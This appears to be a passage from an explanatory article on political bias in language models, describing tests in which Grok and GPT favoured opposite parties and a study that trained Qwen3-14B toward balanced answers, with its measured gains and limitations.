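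Fisher and colleagues also consider neutrality across all the models that people use, which would require a variety of political views. Grok and GPT together would do well by this standard if they behaved as they did in Convovo's test, where one nearly always picked Republicans and the other nearly always picked Democrats. But someone who used only one of them would nearly always get recommendations for the same party.

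Phan and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-14B, to be both helpful and balanced. Its Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score on Anthropic's test, which they hadn't used for training, rose from 82% to 98%. These results are good evidence that developers can train a model to treat opposing requests more equally, though other language models did the grading.

The training rewarded answers that fell midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning example, both written by a model. If one example was more extreme than the other, the midpoint would be off-centre, and the training would reward slanted answers as if they were balanced. Phan and colleagues acknowledge this risk and note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus. They suggest that developers could aim instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a small group of randomly chosen people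 who discuss an issue and recommend a policy. Assemblies in Sweden and the United States might recommend different policies, so a developer would still have to choose which assembly to follow.
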